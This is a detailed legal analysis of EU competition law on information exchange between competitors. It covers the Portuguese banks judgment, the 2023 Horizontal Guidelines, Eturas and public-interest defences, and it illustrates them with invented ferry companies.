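Information is confidential if no company active on the market knows it yet. A court is unlikely to read this definition literally, because that would reward the banks for talking to more competitors. A bank's plan would stop being confidential as soon as the bank told one competitor, and the bank could then safely tell the other twelve.

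Information is strategic if, alone or combined with what the recipients already know, it can reveal how a company intends to compete. In its own summary of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this concept broadly, to cover any data not already known that is likely to reduce uncertainty about a competitor's future conduct on something that matters for competition in that market. Future prices and the factors that determine them are the clearest example.

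Disclosing plans matters more than disclosing past facts because the recipient does not have to infer what its competitor will do. If Norda tells Velin, the invented ferry company, that it will raise its rates by 6 per cent in May, Velin knows what to expect. Learning that Norda carried 4,000 lorries in March would still leave Velin to guess whether Norda will raise or lower its rates. The Court therefore held that information about the present or the past is strategic only if the recipient can use it to predict a competitor's conduct or reactions "with sufficient precision".

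At paragraph 80 the Court went further and held that companies which exchange their future intentions on matters such as credit spreads can have no objective aim other than distorting competition. Its formal answer was that the banks' exchange was a restriction by object provided that they shared, at least, the spreads they intended to apply in the future. An authority that could prove only an exchange of spreads already in force would have to show what competitors could infer from them about the banks' future conduct.

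The banks tried several other arguments:

| What the banks argued | How the Court answered |
|---|---|
| **They exchanged the information only once or twice a year** | A single contact can be enough to remove uncertainty |
| **The exchange let them compare their offers cheaply** | Companies may share good management or production methods, but this does not excuse sharing confidential plans |
| **Spreads were only one part of the price, and only a starting point for negotiation** | One part is enough, and customers use the opening rate to choose which banks to negotiate with |
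| **Changes took effect by the next working day, and a competitor needed weeks to respond** | Early notice still let competitors respond sooner than they otherwise could |
| **There was no sign that any bank had changed its prices in response** | An authority does not have to prove effects, or that the banks really used the information |

The answer about opening rates is stronger than the one the Court gave Dole. A family looking for a mortgage may ask two or three banks for an offer, and will usually leave out those with the highest advertised rates. A bank that raises its opening rate when its competitors don't may never get the chance to offer that family a discount.

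The last answer in the table does not abolish the presumption of causal connection, which a bank could still try to rebut.

### Last month's lending

The Court was more lenient about production volumes. It accepted that such figures can reveal that a company has departed from an established pattern, particularly if they are detailed and identify each company. If a bank has promised not to cut its spreads and its lending suddenly doubles, the other members of the cartel will have reason to suspect that it broke its promise. But the Portuguese authority had not accused the banks of making any such promise.

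Because there was no cartel to monitor, the Court thought past volumes alone were unlikely to reveal the banks' intentions or lead them to behave alike. But an authority must also consider what recipients can learn by combining different kinds of information.

Suppose a bank reports that it lent €40 million in home loans in April and €60 million in May. A competitor can see that lending rose, but not whether the cause was a lower spread, a new advertising campaign or a large housing development. If the competitor also has the bank's spread tables for both months and its planned spreads for June, it can combine them with the volumes to work out which customers the bank won, roughly what discount attracted them and whether the bank plans to keep offering it.

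The Court did not have to decide whether exchanging the volumes alone would have restricted competition by object, because the banks had also shared their future spreads. The banks said they had never disclosed the factors behind each risk level, so the Court left the Portuguese court to decide whether competitors could have understood the risk tables well enough to learn anything from them.

In the judgment, the Court was discussing restrictions by object, so an authority can still prove that an exchange of past data restricts competition by effect. The tractor makers, for example, lost their case over sales figures that contained no plans. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Stand-alone’ info-sharing may infringe EU law* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the judgment that companies are unlikely to infringe competition law if they share only backward-looking information.

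### Information the law required the banks to disclose

The banks also argued that much of the information was not secret. Consumer law required them to disclose their prices to the public, and accounting and stock market rules required them to report sales volumes, market shares and average spreads. Anyone could have collected their terms by visiting branches or looking at websites.

Portugal's central bank introduced detailed disclosure rules only in October 2009, when the exchange had been going on for more than seven years. Banks had to display a complete list of prices in their branches and on their websites, and keep an up-to-date leaflet of representative interest rates for their usual business.

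At paragraph 83, the Court held that companies cannot infringe Article 101 by exchanging information that national law requires them to disclose. Such an exchange cannot influence the market any more than complying with the law already does, and the companies are not responsible for what the law makes them do. The Court relied on *Ladbroke*, the French betting case.

In paragraph 84, the Court said that companies cannot use this defence if the information goes beyond what the law requires them to publish "and" if they exchanged it before the duty to publish arose. Either condition should be enough to defeat the defence, although the "and", read literally, might mean that both must be met. This follows from the reasoning in paragraph 83, since a bank that sends a competitor extra details, or the required details a week early, gives it something the law did not require the bank to disclose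 at that time. The same rule will matter to AI developers, because the EU's AI Act requires them to make certain disclosures.

Suppose national law requires ferry companies to publish their standard freight rates online at 9 a.m. on the day they take effect. Norda publishes its new rates on 1 May, and at 10 a.m. its sales director emails the page to Velin. Velin could have found the page in a minute, so the email adds nothing to the required disclosure and does not infringe Article 101.

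If she sent Velin the same page on 24 April instead, she would lose the defence, because Velin would know Norda's rates a week before Norda's customers did. She would also lose it if she waited until 1 May but attached a list of the discounts that Norda intends to offer its twenty largest customers, because the law requires Norda to publish only its standard rates.

The Court left it to the Portuguese court to compare what the banks had exchanged with what they had to publish, and when. That court had already found that the exchanged information differed from what the banks gave consumers and was much more complete and systematic. A competitor could not have learned of a spread that a bank had decided on but not yet introduced, even by visiting every branch.

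### Rantos and the argument over how far the Court went

In October 2023, Advocate General Rantos advised the Court to treat the exchange of future spreads as a restriction by object, but to be careful about treating the exchange of past volumes the same way. The Court reached broadly the same result with shorter reasoning, which is why lawyers disagree about whether it widened the by-object category.

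In *T-Mobile* and earlier judgments, the Court had condemned exchanges that reduce or remove uncertainty on the market. *The Banks Strike Back* (Röhrig and Stoicescu, 2023) explains that, in Rantos's view, the Court had never made clear whether this formula identified restrictions by object, by effect or both. He thought it identified restrictions in general, so an authority alleging a restriction by object would also have to show that the exchange was harmful enough to make a study of its effects unnecessary.

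Rantos proposed two steps. An authority should first ask whether reliable experience shows that this type of conduct is harmful. Without such experience, it can still proceed if the harm is obvious or the conduct has "no credible explanation" other than restricting competition, according to legal commentary on LexBlog. It should then carry out a "basic reality check" to see whether anything about the market casts doubt on its first conclusion.

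The exchange of future spreads easily met both steps of the test. Rantos thought there was ample experience of the harm done by exchanging future prices, and the banks had shared the spreads only among themselves, in a highly concentrated market. He did not find the facts about past volumes sufficient, even though the four largest banks had 69 per cent of the market and the figures were only a month old. He did not rule out that recent figures for each company could sometimes reveal its plans as clearly as a forecast.

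The Court also said that the by-object category must be interpreted strictly, as it had since *Cartes Bancaires*. But it held that an exchange that removes uncertainty about competitors' future conduct can be regarded as harmful by its very nature, and that exchanging confidential and strategic information is enough. Rantos had wanted a clear distinction between reducing uncertainty and restricting competition by object, and the Court's shorter test leaves much less of one.

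Murray (2024), in *Standalone Information Exchange*, found "no surprises" in the Court's treatment of information about future prices, and thought it had clearly explained the terms "confidential" and "strategic". On this view, the judgment applied settled law to a severe case. The largest banks in a concentrated market had secretly shared their future prices for more than ten years, and it is hard to think of a sensible test that would have allowed this. The Court's formal answer also lists those facts, including market concentration and barriers to entry.

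Mondaq's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* criticises the judgment, arguing that it increases legal uncertainty and therefore the risk for companies. LexBlog considers the judgment important because it confirms that an exchange can be a restriction by object without a wider cartel or any proven effect on the market.

The disagreement is easier to see in a market unlike Portuguese banking. If two of a city's sixty independent bakeries tell each other what they will charge for bread next month, the information will not lead them both to raise their prices, because customers can go to the other 58. An authority could not show that it would inevitably make them behave alike. But the information is confidential and reveals each bakery's pricing strategy, so it seems to satisfy the shorter test.

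The two bakers could still argue that the context makes their exchange harmless, since the Court requires authorities to consider the structure of the market. That would be a good argument under Rantos's reality check, but it is less certain to succeed under the judgment, because the Court also described exchanges about future prices as inherently anti-competitive.

Murray raises a similar doubt about employers who exchange information on pay, where it is less obvious that harm is certain enough to skip the analysis of effects. The same difficulty arises with information on quality or technology, because authorities have less experience with it than with information on prices.

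The Court's reasoning in paragraphs 60 to 65 is broader than the banks' case required, although those who say the Court only applied existing law are right about the result. An authority will be able to quote that reasoning against companies whose exchanges were much less serious. Whether this widens the by-object category depends on how strictly later courts insist on examining the context.

### How the banks escaped the fines

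On 20 September 2024 the Portuguese Competition Court upheld the €225 million in fines. The judge, Mariana Gomes Machado, called the offence "very serious" and said the banks' conduct had harmed consumers, according to Portugal Resident's *Court confirms €225 million fine for ‘banking cartel’*. Eleven banks appealed.

On 10 February 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal decided by a majority that the case was time-barred. Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa's *Nota à imprensa* (2025) sets out the calculation. Portugal's 2012 competition law allowed at most ten years and six months, made up of a basic period of five years, a further two and a half years, and up to three years for suspensions. The exchange had ended in March 2013, so time ran out on 1 September 2023. Special Covid-19 rules could have extended this only to 11 February 2024, still more than five months before the judgment in Luxembourg.

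When the Portuguese Competition Court referred the case in May 2022, it warned that the limitation period might expire on 30 March 2023 and asked the Court of Justice to use its accelerated procedure. The President of the Court of Justice refused, partly because the Portuguese court had itself said that the reference would suspend the limitation period. The President also noted that that court had dealt with the case for two and a half years before referring it, which made the matter look less urgent.

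The Lisbon Court of Appeal then held that a reference to the Court of Justice does not by itself suspend the limitation period. The case had spent almost 27 months there. If that time had not counted, the deadline would have moved from September 2023 to about the end of November 2025, more than nine months after the appeal judgment.

The competition authority told the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) that it would look for every possible way to have the decision re-examined. It turned to the Constitutional Court, which rejected its final complaint on 25 August 2025. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that this made the Lisbon ruling final and cancelled all eleven banks' fines. A 2022 reform had extended how long an appeal can suspend the limitation period, but the Lisbon court held that the reform did not apply to this case.

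The two sides still disagreed about what the banks had done. At parliamentary hearings Bento, speaking for the banking industry, pointed out that nobody had shown or even alleged harm to customers, and that Portuguese spreads had been below the euro area average. According to The Portugal Post's *Portuguese Banks Escape €225M in Cartel Fines*, he also said that the banks should be presumed innocent because no finding against them had become final. That is a fair point about their legal position, but the fines lapsed because of delay, not because a court found the exchange lawful. The Court of Justice's July 2024 interpretation of Article 101 still binds national courts in other cases.

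The banks also face claims for damages. In July 2024, the consumer association Ius Omnibus said it was pursuing five class actions and estimated the total damage at more than €5.5 billion (*European Court upholds AdC's decision in Banking Cartel case*). To win compensation, consumers would have to prove that the exchange made their loans more expensive, which the authority never tried to prove.

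## The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines: what the Commission tells companies

Asnef-Equifax could ask the Spanish authorities to approve its credit register in advance. Since May 2004, companies have normally had to judge for themselves whether an information exchange complies with Article 101, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission wrote the Horizontal Guidelines to help them. It rewrote chapter 6, on information exchange, to take account of court judgments and its own decisions (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2023). The new version came into force on 21 July 2023.

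The European Commission presents the Guidelines as an aid to self-assessment and warns in paragraph 4 that they are not a "checklist" to apply mechanically. They are not legislation and do not bind the courts, which interpret Article 101 for themselves. They predate the Portuguese banks judgment by a year, so they do not contain the Court's definitions of confidential and strategic information. A more recent official account is the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note for the OECD.

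### Benefits and dangers

The Commission starts the chapter with the benefits of exchanging information. It accepts that companies can become more efficient by comparing themselves with competitors, keep smaller stocks, and use shared data to develop better products or train algorithms (paragraph 373). An exchange can also be a necessary part of a lawful joint project, in which case it is lawful too (paragraph 369). If Norda and Velin, the two invented ferry companies, lawfully buy fuel together, each has to say how much it needs. They do not need to reveal their freight rates to each other, and if they do, the Commission will assess that disclosure separately.

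The main danger of an information exchange is collusion. The other is that it shuts out companies that take no part. This can happen if most suppliers in a market pool data that everyone needs to compete and refuse to let the others use it (paragraph 382).

### What makes information sensitive

Information is commercially sensitive if it is likely to influence competitors' strategy by reducing their uncertainty about the market (paragraph 384). The European Commission adds that a company facing real competition would want to keep such information to itself. Its examples include prices, costs, capacity, market shares, customers and plans to enter or leave a market. False information can also be commercially sensitive. If Norda falsely tells Velin that it will raise its rates by 8 per cent, Velin may still raise its own.

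General information about an industry is usually not sensitive. In paragraph 386 the Commission gives the examples of public policy, technical standards, health and safety, and technology that is not proprietary. It does not include a company's own plans in this category. Norda's chief engineer may tell Velin's how well a widely sold type of battery withstands salt air, but not that Norda will fit it to two ships next spring.

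Information becomes less sensitive with age, faster in some markets than others. The Commission suggests treating it as historical once its age is several times the average length of pricing cycles or contracts in the industry (paragraph 394). Norda's rates from three or four years ago would probably qualify if hauliers sign one-year contracts with it, while last winter's rates might qualify if they book month by month. But in *Sony* (2019), the General Court found that the results of past auctions were highly relevant to competitors, both for monitoring one another and for future contracts.

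Figures that combine many companies' data are usually safe to exchange, because nobody can tell which company did what. In a market with very few companies, however, even combined figures may help companies collude. Suppose three cement makers with equal sales have secretly agreed to charge €100 a tonne, and one of them cuts its price to €91. Their trade association then reports an average price of €97. The other two can each tell that somebody has broken the agreement, and can retaliate by cutting their own prices even without knowing who it was. Raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, particularly if each company analyses it by its own methods (paragraph 392).

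Published information is usually not sensitive either, as long as competitors and customers can get it easily. A rival's rates are not public if a company would have to telephone dozens of customers to piece them together. The Commission also warns, in paragraph 389, that competitors can add something to a public fact. Norda's sales director discloses nothing new if she forwards the port's published traffic figures to Velin, but if she adds that neither company needs to offer discounts with traffic like this, she is telling Velin that she would like it not to discount.

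### How the market changes the answer

Exchanging the same information is more likely to lead to collusion in some markets than in others. Besides concentration and barriers to entry, which mattered in the tractor and banking cases, paragraph 412 lists similar costs and products and stable demand as conditions that make collusion more likely. How often companies exchange information also matters. Petrol stations may learn little from a quarterly exchange if their rivals change prices several times a day, but the same exchange may be enough to support collusion where companies revise prices only a few times a year.

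The Commission makes two points about transparency that are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In paragraph 412 it regards further exchanges as more problematic if the market is already transparent, because companies have less uncertainty left to compete on. In paragraph 424 it regards an exchange that adds little transparency as less likely to harm competition. If Norda and Velin already know each other's rates and timetables, for example, their plans for new ships may be the only thing that either still has to guess. Disclosing those plans would therefore be serious, while repeating the known rates would add almost no transparency.

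### The by-object list

A company that still considers the information sensitive has to ask whether exchanging it would restrict competition by object. The Commission uses the *T-Mobile* formula about the timing, extent and details of a competitor's next move, and in paragraph 414 it lists six kinds of exchange that met the test in earlier cases:

| Information exchanged | Authority the Commission cites |
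|---|---|
| **Current prices and future pricing intentions** | *Infineon* and *Philips* judgments |
| **Current and future production capacity** | *Infineon* and *Philips* judgments |
| **Current or future commercial strategy** | *Infineon* judgment |
| **Forecasts of current and future demand** | *Samsung SDI* judgment |
| **Forecasts of future sales** | *Infineon* judgment |
| **Future product characteristics that matter to consumers** | Car emissions decision |

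The list does not make every exchange on these subjects unlawful. The Commission introduces it as a record of findings in "individual cases", each of which depended on its own facts. Four of the six entries come from *Infineon* and *Philips*, which concerned the same cartel in smart card chips. The entry on product characteristics has the weakest support, because no court reviewed the car emissions decision it is based on.

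The Commission is also cautious in its first example (paragraph 429). Three companies with 80 per cent of a stable market that is hard to enter frequently tell one another their variable costs, and claim that they do this to become more efficient. The Commission concludes only that the exchange "may" be a restriction by object, depending on the context. If it is not, the Commission would expect it to have harmful effects. The Commission would probably also refuse an exemption, because a third party could instead collect the figures and produce an anonymous ranking.

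In paragraph 415 the Commission considers competitors that lobby together on environmental rules. They may compare the environmental features of their existing products if the information is historical and reveals nothing about anyone's strategy. If they discuss products in development, they risk reaching an understanding that none of them will sell anything cleaner than the law requires, and that would be a restriction by object.

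A company also cannot assume that a subject missing from the list is safe. The European Union describes commercially sensitive information as an "open-ended category" in its 2026 note.

### The narrower wording of 2011

In its previous guidelines, the European Commission (2011) named only one kind of exchange that companies should expect it to treat as a restriction by object. This was exchanging individualised data on intended future prices or quantities, meaning data about each company's own plans. Quantities included future sales, market shares and territories. The Commission thought that companies were less likely to have a good reason for exchanging plans than for exchanging actual data.

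Suppose Norda tells Velin that its next ships will have charging points for electric lorries. In 2011 a lawyer could have pointed out that this was neither a price nor a quantity, so an authority might have to prove harmful effects. Since 2023, however, the Commission's list has included future product characteristics.

The 2023 Guidelines changed the wording more than the law. In 2011, the Commission already treated any exchange whose objective was to restrict competition as a restriction by object. The 2011 wording was easier to apply, but a company that read it as a complete list of by-object exchanges could have badly misjudged the legal risk of exchanging information about capacity or strategy.

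In its 2011 Guidelines, the Commission noted that coordination may be harder where innovation is important, because a significant innovation can give one company a major advantage over its rivals. The new list of market characteristics omits this point, but the list is not exhaustive, so companies can still make this argument.

### One-way, indirect and public disclosure

A company can infringe Article 101 by receiving information without giving any in return. Suppose Norda's sales director sends her counterpart at Velin a chat message with Norda's rates for June, and he reads it without replying. The presumption of causal connection then applies to Velin, and both companies may be liable. If he objects at once, Norda could still be liable, but the authority would have to prove a concerted practice, which requires more than one company (paragraph 435).

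Competitors can also pass on information through a third party, such as a supplier, a trade association or a shared pricing program. Suppose Norda gives its June rates to a freight agent who also works for Velin. Norda is liable if it intended the agent to tell Velin, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk (paragraph 403). The agent can be liable too. But Norda is not liable if the agent passes on the rates without telling Norda, and Norda had no reason to expect it. Competition law does not prevent a haulier from showing Norda's quote to Velin to bargain for a better price.

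Public announcements are harder to judge because customers hear them too. A petrol station that displays today's prices helps drivers, even though its competitors can read the sign. Announcing intentions helps customers less, because the company can still change its mind, while its competitors learn what it is considering. In the Commission's example, the chief executive of a large producer says on an earnings call that margins are too low and the whole industry needs to raise its prices. She adds that she would go along with any increase her competitors announced. If they respond with similar statements, or act on hers, the conduct may be a restriction by object (paragraph 432). In 2011 the Commission wrote that a genuinely public announcement "generally" was not a concerted practice, with an exception for invitations to collude, but it now says only that publicity does not rule out a concerted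 practice.

### A message to the travel agents

*Eturas* (C-74/14), a Lithuanian case from January 2016, shows what can happen to companies that receive a message and do nothing. The companies were travel agencies licensed to use E-TURAS, an online system for selling holidays through their own websites. The licence did not allow Eturas, the company that ran the system, to change an agency's prices. Each agency had a mailbox in the system and had to open a message to read it.

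According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency on 25 August 2009 and asked it to vote on reducing the online discount from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. At 12:20 pm on 27 August, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through the internal mailbox. From 2 pm that day, the system would automatically reduce any larger discount to 3 per cent. The message said the cap would help to "preserve the amount of the commission" and to "normalise the conditions of competition".

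On a holiday costing €1,000, a customer who would have saved €40 now saved €30. Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight of them then advertised a 3 per cent discount on their websites.

One agency reported the matter to the Lithuanian Competition Council, which found in 2012 that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in an anti-competitive practice until the end of March 2010. It imposed 29 fines totalling 5 million litas, or about €1.4 million, but did not fine the agency that had reported the matter. The Council reasoned that an agency that used the system without objecting could assume that all the others would also keep to the cap, so the agencies had in effect told one another their future discounts.

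Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, because E-TURAS brought in very little of their turnover. Others had sold nothing through the system at the time. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court doubted whether it could fine a company on the assumption that the company had read its messages, and asked the European Court of Justice for guidance.

The Court first considered what the agencies knew. National rules govern how to prove knowledge, whereas the presumption of causal connection is part of EU law. But because of the presumption of innocence, a court may not conclude that an agency knew or ought to have known of the message merely because somebody sent it. The court may presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports it, but the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that it never received the message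 or did not open it until later. The software's cap on discounts did not make an agency liable if it knew nothing of the message, unless other evidence showed that it had tacitly agreed.

A court could presume that an agency that knew of the message and stayed silent had tacitly assented to the cap. Such silence encourages an infringement to continue and makes it harder to discover. An agency could escape liability by objecting clearly and expressly to the administrator, by reporting the matter, or by showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3 per cent. It did not have to write to every competitor that had received the message, because it could not know who they were.

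The Commission's guidance is stricter than the judgment. Paragraph 397 mentions only objecting and reporting as ways to rebut the presumption, and in its 2026 note the European Union writes that a recipient "must" do one or the other. The Court held that other means were also available in a case like this, where there was no anti-competitive meeting, and its ruling prevails over the guidance. An agency that kept giving 5 per cent discounts therefore has a defence even if it never complained. It would still have been wiser to object on the day, because an email is easier to produce years later than a complete history of discounts.

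### Refusing information and handling it safely

In paragraph 410 the Commission explains how to object at a meeting. Suppose Norda's sales director starts discussing her June rates at a trade association lunch. Velin's manager should say at once that he cannot discuss them and ask her to change the subject. If she continues, he should leave and make his reason obvious to everyone present. He should ensure that the minutes record his objection and departure, or write them down himself if nobody is taking minutes. Leaving with an excuse about a phone call would not be enough, because his intentions are judged by how the others understood them.

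Preparation makes such situations less likely. The Commission recommends that companies check the agenda before a meeting and consider bringing a competition lawyer. Accurate minutes circulated soon afterwards also help a company notice and object to a disclosure it missed at the time.

A company sometimes needs a competitor's sensitive information. If Velin is considering buying Norda, it has to review Norda's contracts to judge what the company is worth. It can assign that review to a clean team, a small group of people who have no part in its commercial operations and are bound by strict confidentiality rules (paragraph 407). The team could tell Velin's board how much Norda's contracts are worth without telling the sales department what each haulier pays. Companies can also use a trustee, an independent outsider who collects their data and returns only combined results.

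These measures reduce the risk but do not guarantee that an exchange is lawful, and the Commission still expects a case-by-case assessment. A clean team works only if its members stay away from pricing, because a member who joins the sales department a month later will still know Norda's rates.

### Current data and statements to investors

In a client alert, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, or VBB (2023), said the new guidance made important clarifications but left considerable uncertainty about exchanges of current or recent information, and about what companies may tell their shareholders, for example in earnings calls.

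The complaint about current information is largely justified. Current prices, capacity and strategy all appear in the by-object list, but in paragraph 394 the Commission writes only that exchanging current information "may have restrictive effects". Comparing the age of information with the length of contracts, as the Commission does, helps a company recognise what is old enough to be safe, but doesn't help Norda decide whether it may tell Velin how many lorries it carried last month.

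The Portuguese banks judgment has since made this a little clearer, with its test of whether a competitor can predict future conduct from the information. In its 2026 note, the European Union considers it impossible to define in the abstract how vague information has to be before it is harmless. That is probably true, since the same figure can be useless in one market and revealing in another, but managers still have to guess whether what they tell a competitor is vague enough.

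The criticism is only partly fair when it comes to investors. The Commission accepts in paragraph 387 that companies may have good reasons to inform shareholders about their business, and gives usable advice in paragraph 411. A company should check that a disclosure serves its stated purpose and that its level of detail is necessary. It should talk about its own strategy, not the industry's, and should not make its plans depend on what its competitors do. The chief executive in the Commission's example went against this advice when she called for an industry-wide increase and promised that her company would follow one.

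An honest statement about a company's own plans is harder to assess. Suppose Norda tells investors that it will take one of its five identical ships out of service next year to save money. Investors need to know this to value Norda, and the plan does not depend on what Velin does. But Velin also learns that Norda's capacity will fall by a fifth, and the Commission warns that disclosing planned quantities may lead to collusion. If the law requires Norda to publish the plan, publishing it does not infringe Article 101. But executives often say more on earnings calls than the law requires, and the Guidelines do not specify how much more they can disclose without infringing Article 101.

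An authority would still have to prove a concerted practice, which normally means showing that Velin asked for the information or accepted it. The Commission suggests that a company in Velin's position can reduce its risk by publicly distancing itself from the announcement or reporting it, which is strange advice for a company that has only read a competitor's press release.

The uncertainty now matters in practice. According to the European Union, the Commission's competition department is investigating exchanges in which companies reveal their commercial strategy through earnings calls and press releases.

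## Public-interest aims: whether a good purpose can save an exchange

Companies may tell competitors their plans to rescue an industry, save energy or prevent accidents. If an authority classifies the exchange as a restriction by object, a good purpose does not take it outside Article 101(1). The companies can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3), but they must prove that they meet four strict conditions.

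### The Irish beef plan

In the late 1990s Ireland had far more capacity for slaughtering and boning cattle than it needed. A 1998 study for the Irish government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. The companies that stayed in business (the "stayers") would compensate those that left (the "goers"). A task force set up by the agriculture minister came to similar conclusions in 1999.

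In May 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93 per cent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out such a plan. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) (C-209/07) describes the plan's terms. The goers would remove about 25 per cent of the industry's capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. They would close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete with the stayers for two years. The stayers would pay for this through a levy of €2 on each animal up to their usual number and €11 on each animal above it.

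The Irish competition authority went to court to stop the plan. BIDS replied that it wanted to make the industry more competitive, that the companies staying in the industry could meet all demand, and that up to 90 per cent of that demand came from outside Ireland.

The Court held that the plan was a restriction by object. At paragraph 21 it assumed, for the sake of argument, that the processors wanted to overcome a crisis and did not intend to restrict competition. It considered this irrelevant under what is now Article 101(1), because an agreement can have both an anti-competitive object and legitimate aims. The aims could count only towards an exemption, and the Irish High Court had already held that the plan did not qualify for one.

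The Court relied on the duty to decide alone, which it had set out in *Suiker Unie*. Without the plan, the processors could have become more profitable only by competing harder or by merging. The levy also discouraged the stayers from growing. A stayer that grew from 100,000 to 110,000 cattle a year would have paid €200,000 on the first 100,000 and €110,000 on the additional 10,000.

The official reports did not protect the processors, since no law required them to follow the recommendations. The Court's reasoning would also apply to an exchange of information, although BIDS pointed out that its plan involved none. A processor could not have avoided Article 101(1) by pointing to the crisis if it had privately told its competitors which plants it would close so that they could keep theirs open.

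### An exception for lawyers and swimmers

The Court had already held that some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101(1) because of their purpose. *Wouters* (C-309/99, 2002) concerned a Dutch Bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule limited competition because some clients would have liked to buy legal and accounting advice from the same firm. But the Court held that the Bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of the profession, including lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy.

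In *Meca-Medina* (C-519/04 P, 2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains that the Court refused to exempt "purely sporting" rules from competition law, but let sports bodies justify their restrictions under the *Wouters* test. The anti-doping rules passed that test because they protected athletes' health and fair competition.

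A body that relies on this exception must show that it pursues a legitimate public-interest aim and that the restriction is genuinely necessary to achieve it. The restriction must also go no further than necessary, and in particular must not eliminate all competition.

The exception is poorly suited to a private exchange because the Court has developed it mainly for rules that an association adopts for a whole profession or sport, and which anyone can read and challenge. Two companies that tell each other their plans are not regulating anything. The Court has said that the exception applies "in particular" to such associations, so companies could argue that it covers them too, but they would be asking a court to extend it.

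### Why the exception does not cover restrictions by object

Two football judgments of 21 December 2023 limited the exception further. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, also organise competitions. Their rules required their prior approval for any new club competition, and clubs and players that took part in an unapproved one risked sanctions. The company behind a proposed European Super League challenged those rules in a Spanish court.

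In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that football may need rules on approving new competitions. But FIFA and UEFA had no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory approval criteria, so they could keep out any competitor they liked. The Court classified such rules as a restriction by object. At paragraph 186 it held that the *Wouters* exception does not apply to restrictions by object, whatever legitimate aims the organisation pursues. Such restrictions can be exempted only under Article 101(3).

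The second case, *Royal Antwerp* (C-680/21), concerned rules that required clubs to include a minimum number of "home-grown" players in their teams. According to the Court of Justice's press release, UEFA counted players trained by the club or elsewhere in the same country, while the Belgian association counted only those trained in Belgium. A player and the Belgian club Royal Antwerp argued that the rules limited competition for talented players.

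The Court left it to the Belgian court to decide whether the rules restricted competition by object or by effect. Under the ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Sentencia Royal Antwerp de 21 de diciembre de 2023*, 2023), the associations could use the *Wouters* exception only if the Belgian court found a restriction by effect. They might then argue that the rules encouraged clubs to train young players. If it found a restriction by object, they could rely on that argument only by showing that the rules met all the conditions of Article 101(3).

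This limit makes sense because the conditions of Article 101(3) are stricter than those of the *Wouters* exception, as the Court noted in *Superleague*. If companies could rely on *Wouters* for the most harmful kinds of coordination, they would have little reason to use Article 101(3).

But the limit makes the by-object label more important. After the Portuguese banks judgment, an authority may be able to apply that label to an exchange because it was confidential and revealed a company's future conduct. A company that shared such information for public safety would then lose the *Wouters* exception, just as an ordinary cartel member would.

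### When the purpose affects the classification

The purpose of an exchange can still help a company before an authority considers an exemption, because the by-object test includes the exchange's objective aims. The Spanish credit register avoided the by-object label largely for this reason. But a company's good intentions count for much less if the information it shared does not match them.

Suppose Norda, the invented ferry company, discovers that the batteries in one make of electric lorry can catch fire at sea. Its chief engineer sends the test results to Velin, the only other company on the route. Velin can use them to prevent a fire, and they reveal nothing about Norda's rates or plans. This exchange has an obvious aim other than restricting competition.

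Now suppose she adds that Norda will stop carrying all electric lorries on 1 June. Velin had been wondering whether it would lose those customers to Norda if it turned them away, and it now knows that it would not. She may have been thinking only of safety, but an authority could treat the second message as a disclosure of Norda's commercial strategy and classify it as a restriction by object. Norda would then need an exemption.

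### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

In *Superleague*, the Court confirmed that restrictions by object can qualify for an exemption, and explained at paragraphs 190 to 200 what a company has to prove.

**The conduct must produce efficiency gains** by improving production or distribution, or by promoting technical or economic progress. The gains must benefit the market, not only the companies involved, and outweigh the harm to competition. At paragraph 196 the Court added that laudable aims suffice only if they translate into "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains".

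The benefits of safety measures are difficult to weigh against harm to competition, because these measures often reduce a small risk of a very large loss. If a serious fire would cost €80 million and there is a 1 per cent chance of one each year, halving that risk is worth €400,000 a year. Norda sells €200 million of freight transport a year, so a loss of competition that raised its rates by only 1 per cent would cost its customers €2 million a year. The authority did not have to estimate that harm to find a restriction by object, but Norda has to show that the benefits outweigh it.

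**Users must receive a fair share of the benefit.** In *Superleague* the Court told the Spanish court to examine whether the rules had a favourable impact on each category of users, such as clubs, players and television viewers. This is compatible with *Asnef-Equifax* if it means that individual users may lose as long as their category benefits. Even on that reading, hauliers that use electric lorries would be a problem for Norda's case, because those hauliers might no longer have a ferry.

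**The restriction must be indispensable.** A company fails this condition if it could have achieved the same gains while restricting competition less. The test results were enough for Velin to inspect its ships and refuse dangerous batteries. It did not need to know what Norda would do on 1 June, so the second message fails this condition even if the first was very valuable.

**The companies must not be able to eliminate competition.** The Court treats a large combined market share as a warning sign, but an authority has to look at how the whole market works. Norda and Velin are the only ferry companies on their route, so if both refuse electric lorries, no competition is left for that traffic.

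The company must prove all four conditions with convincing arguments and evidence, and it loses the exemption if it fails any one of them. However, it does not have to answer every conceivable doubt. If its evidence is strong enough to require a response and the authority cannot refute it, a court may conclude that the company has met its burden of proof.

### The washing machine agreement

The Commission accepted a public-interest argument of this kind when it exempted an agreement between washing machine makers. Their European association, CECED, had notified the agreement in October 1997. The decision probably dates from 24 January 2000, the date given in CECED (2004), because vLex reports that the Commission announced it on 11 February 2000. The Official Journal's date of 24 January 1999 is probably an error.

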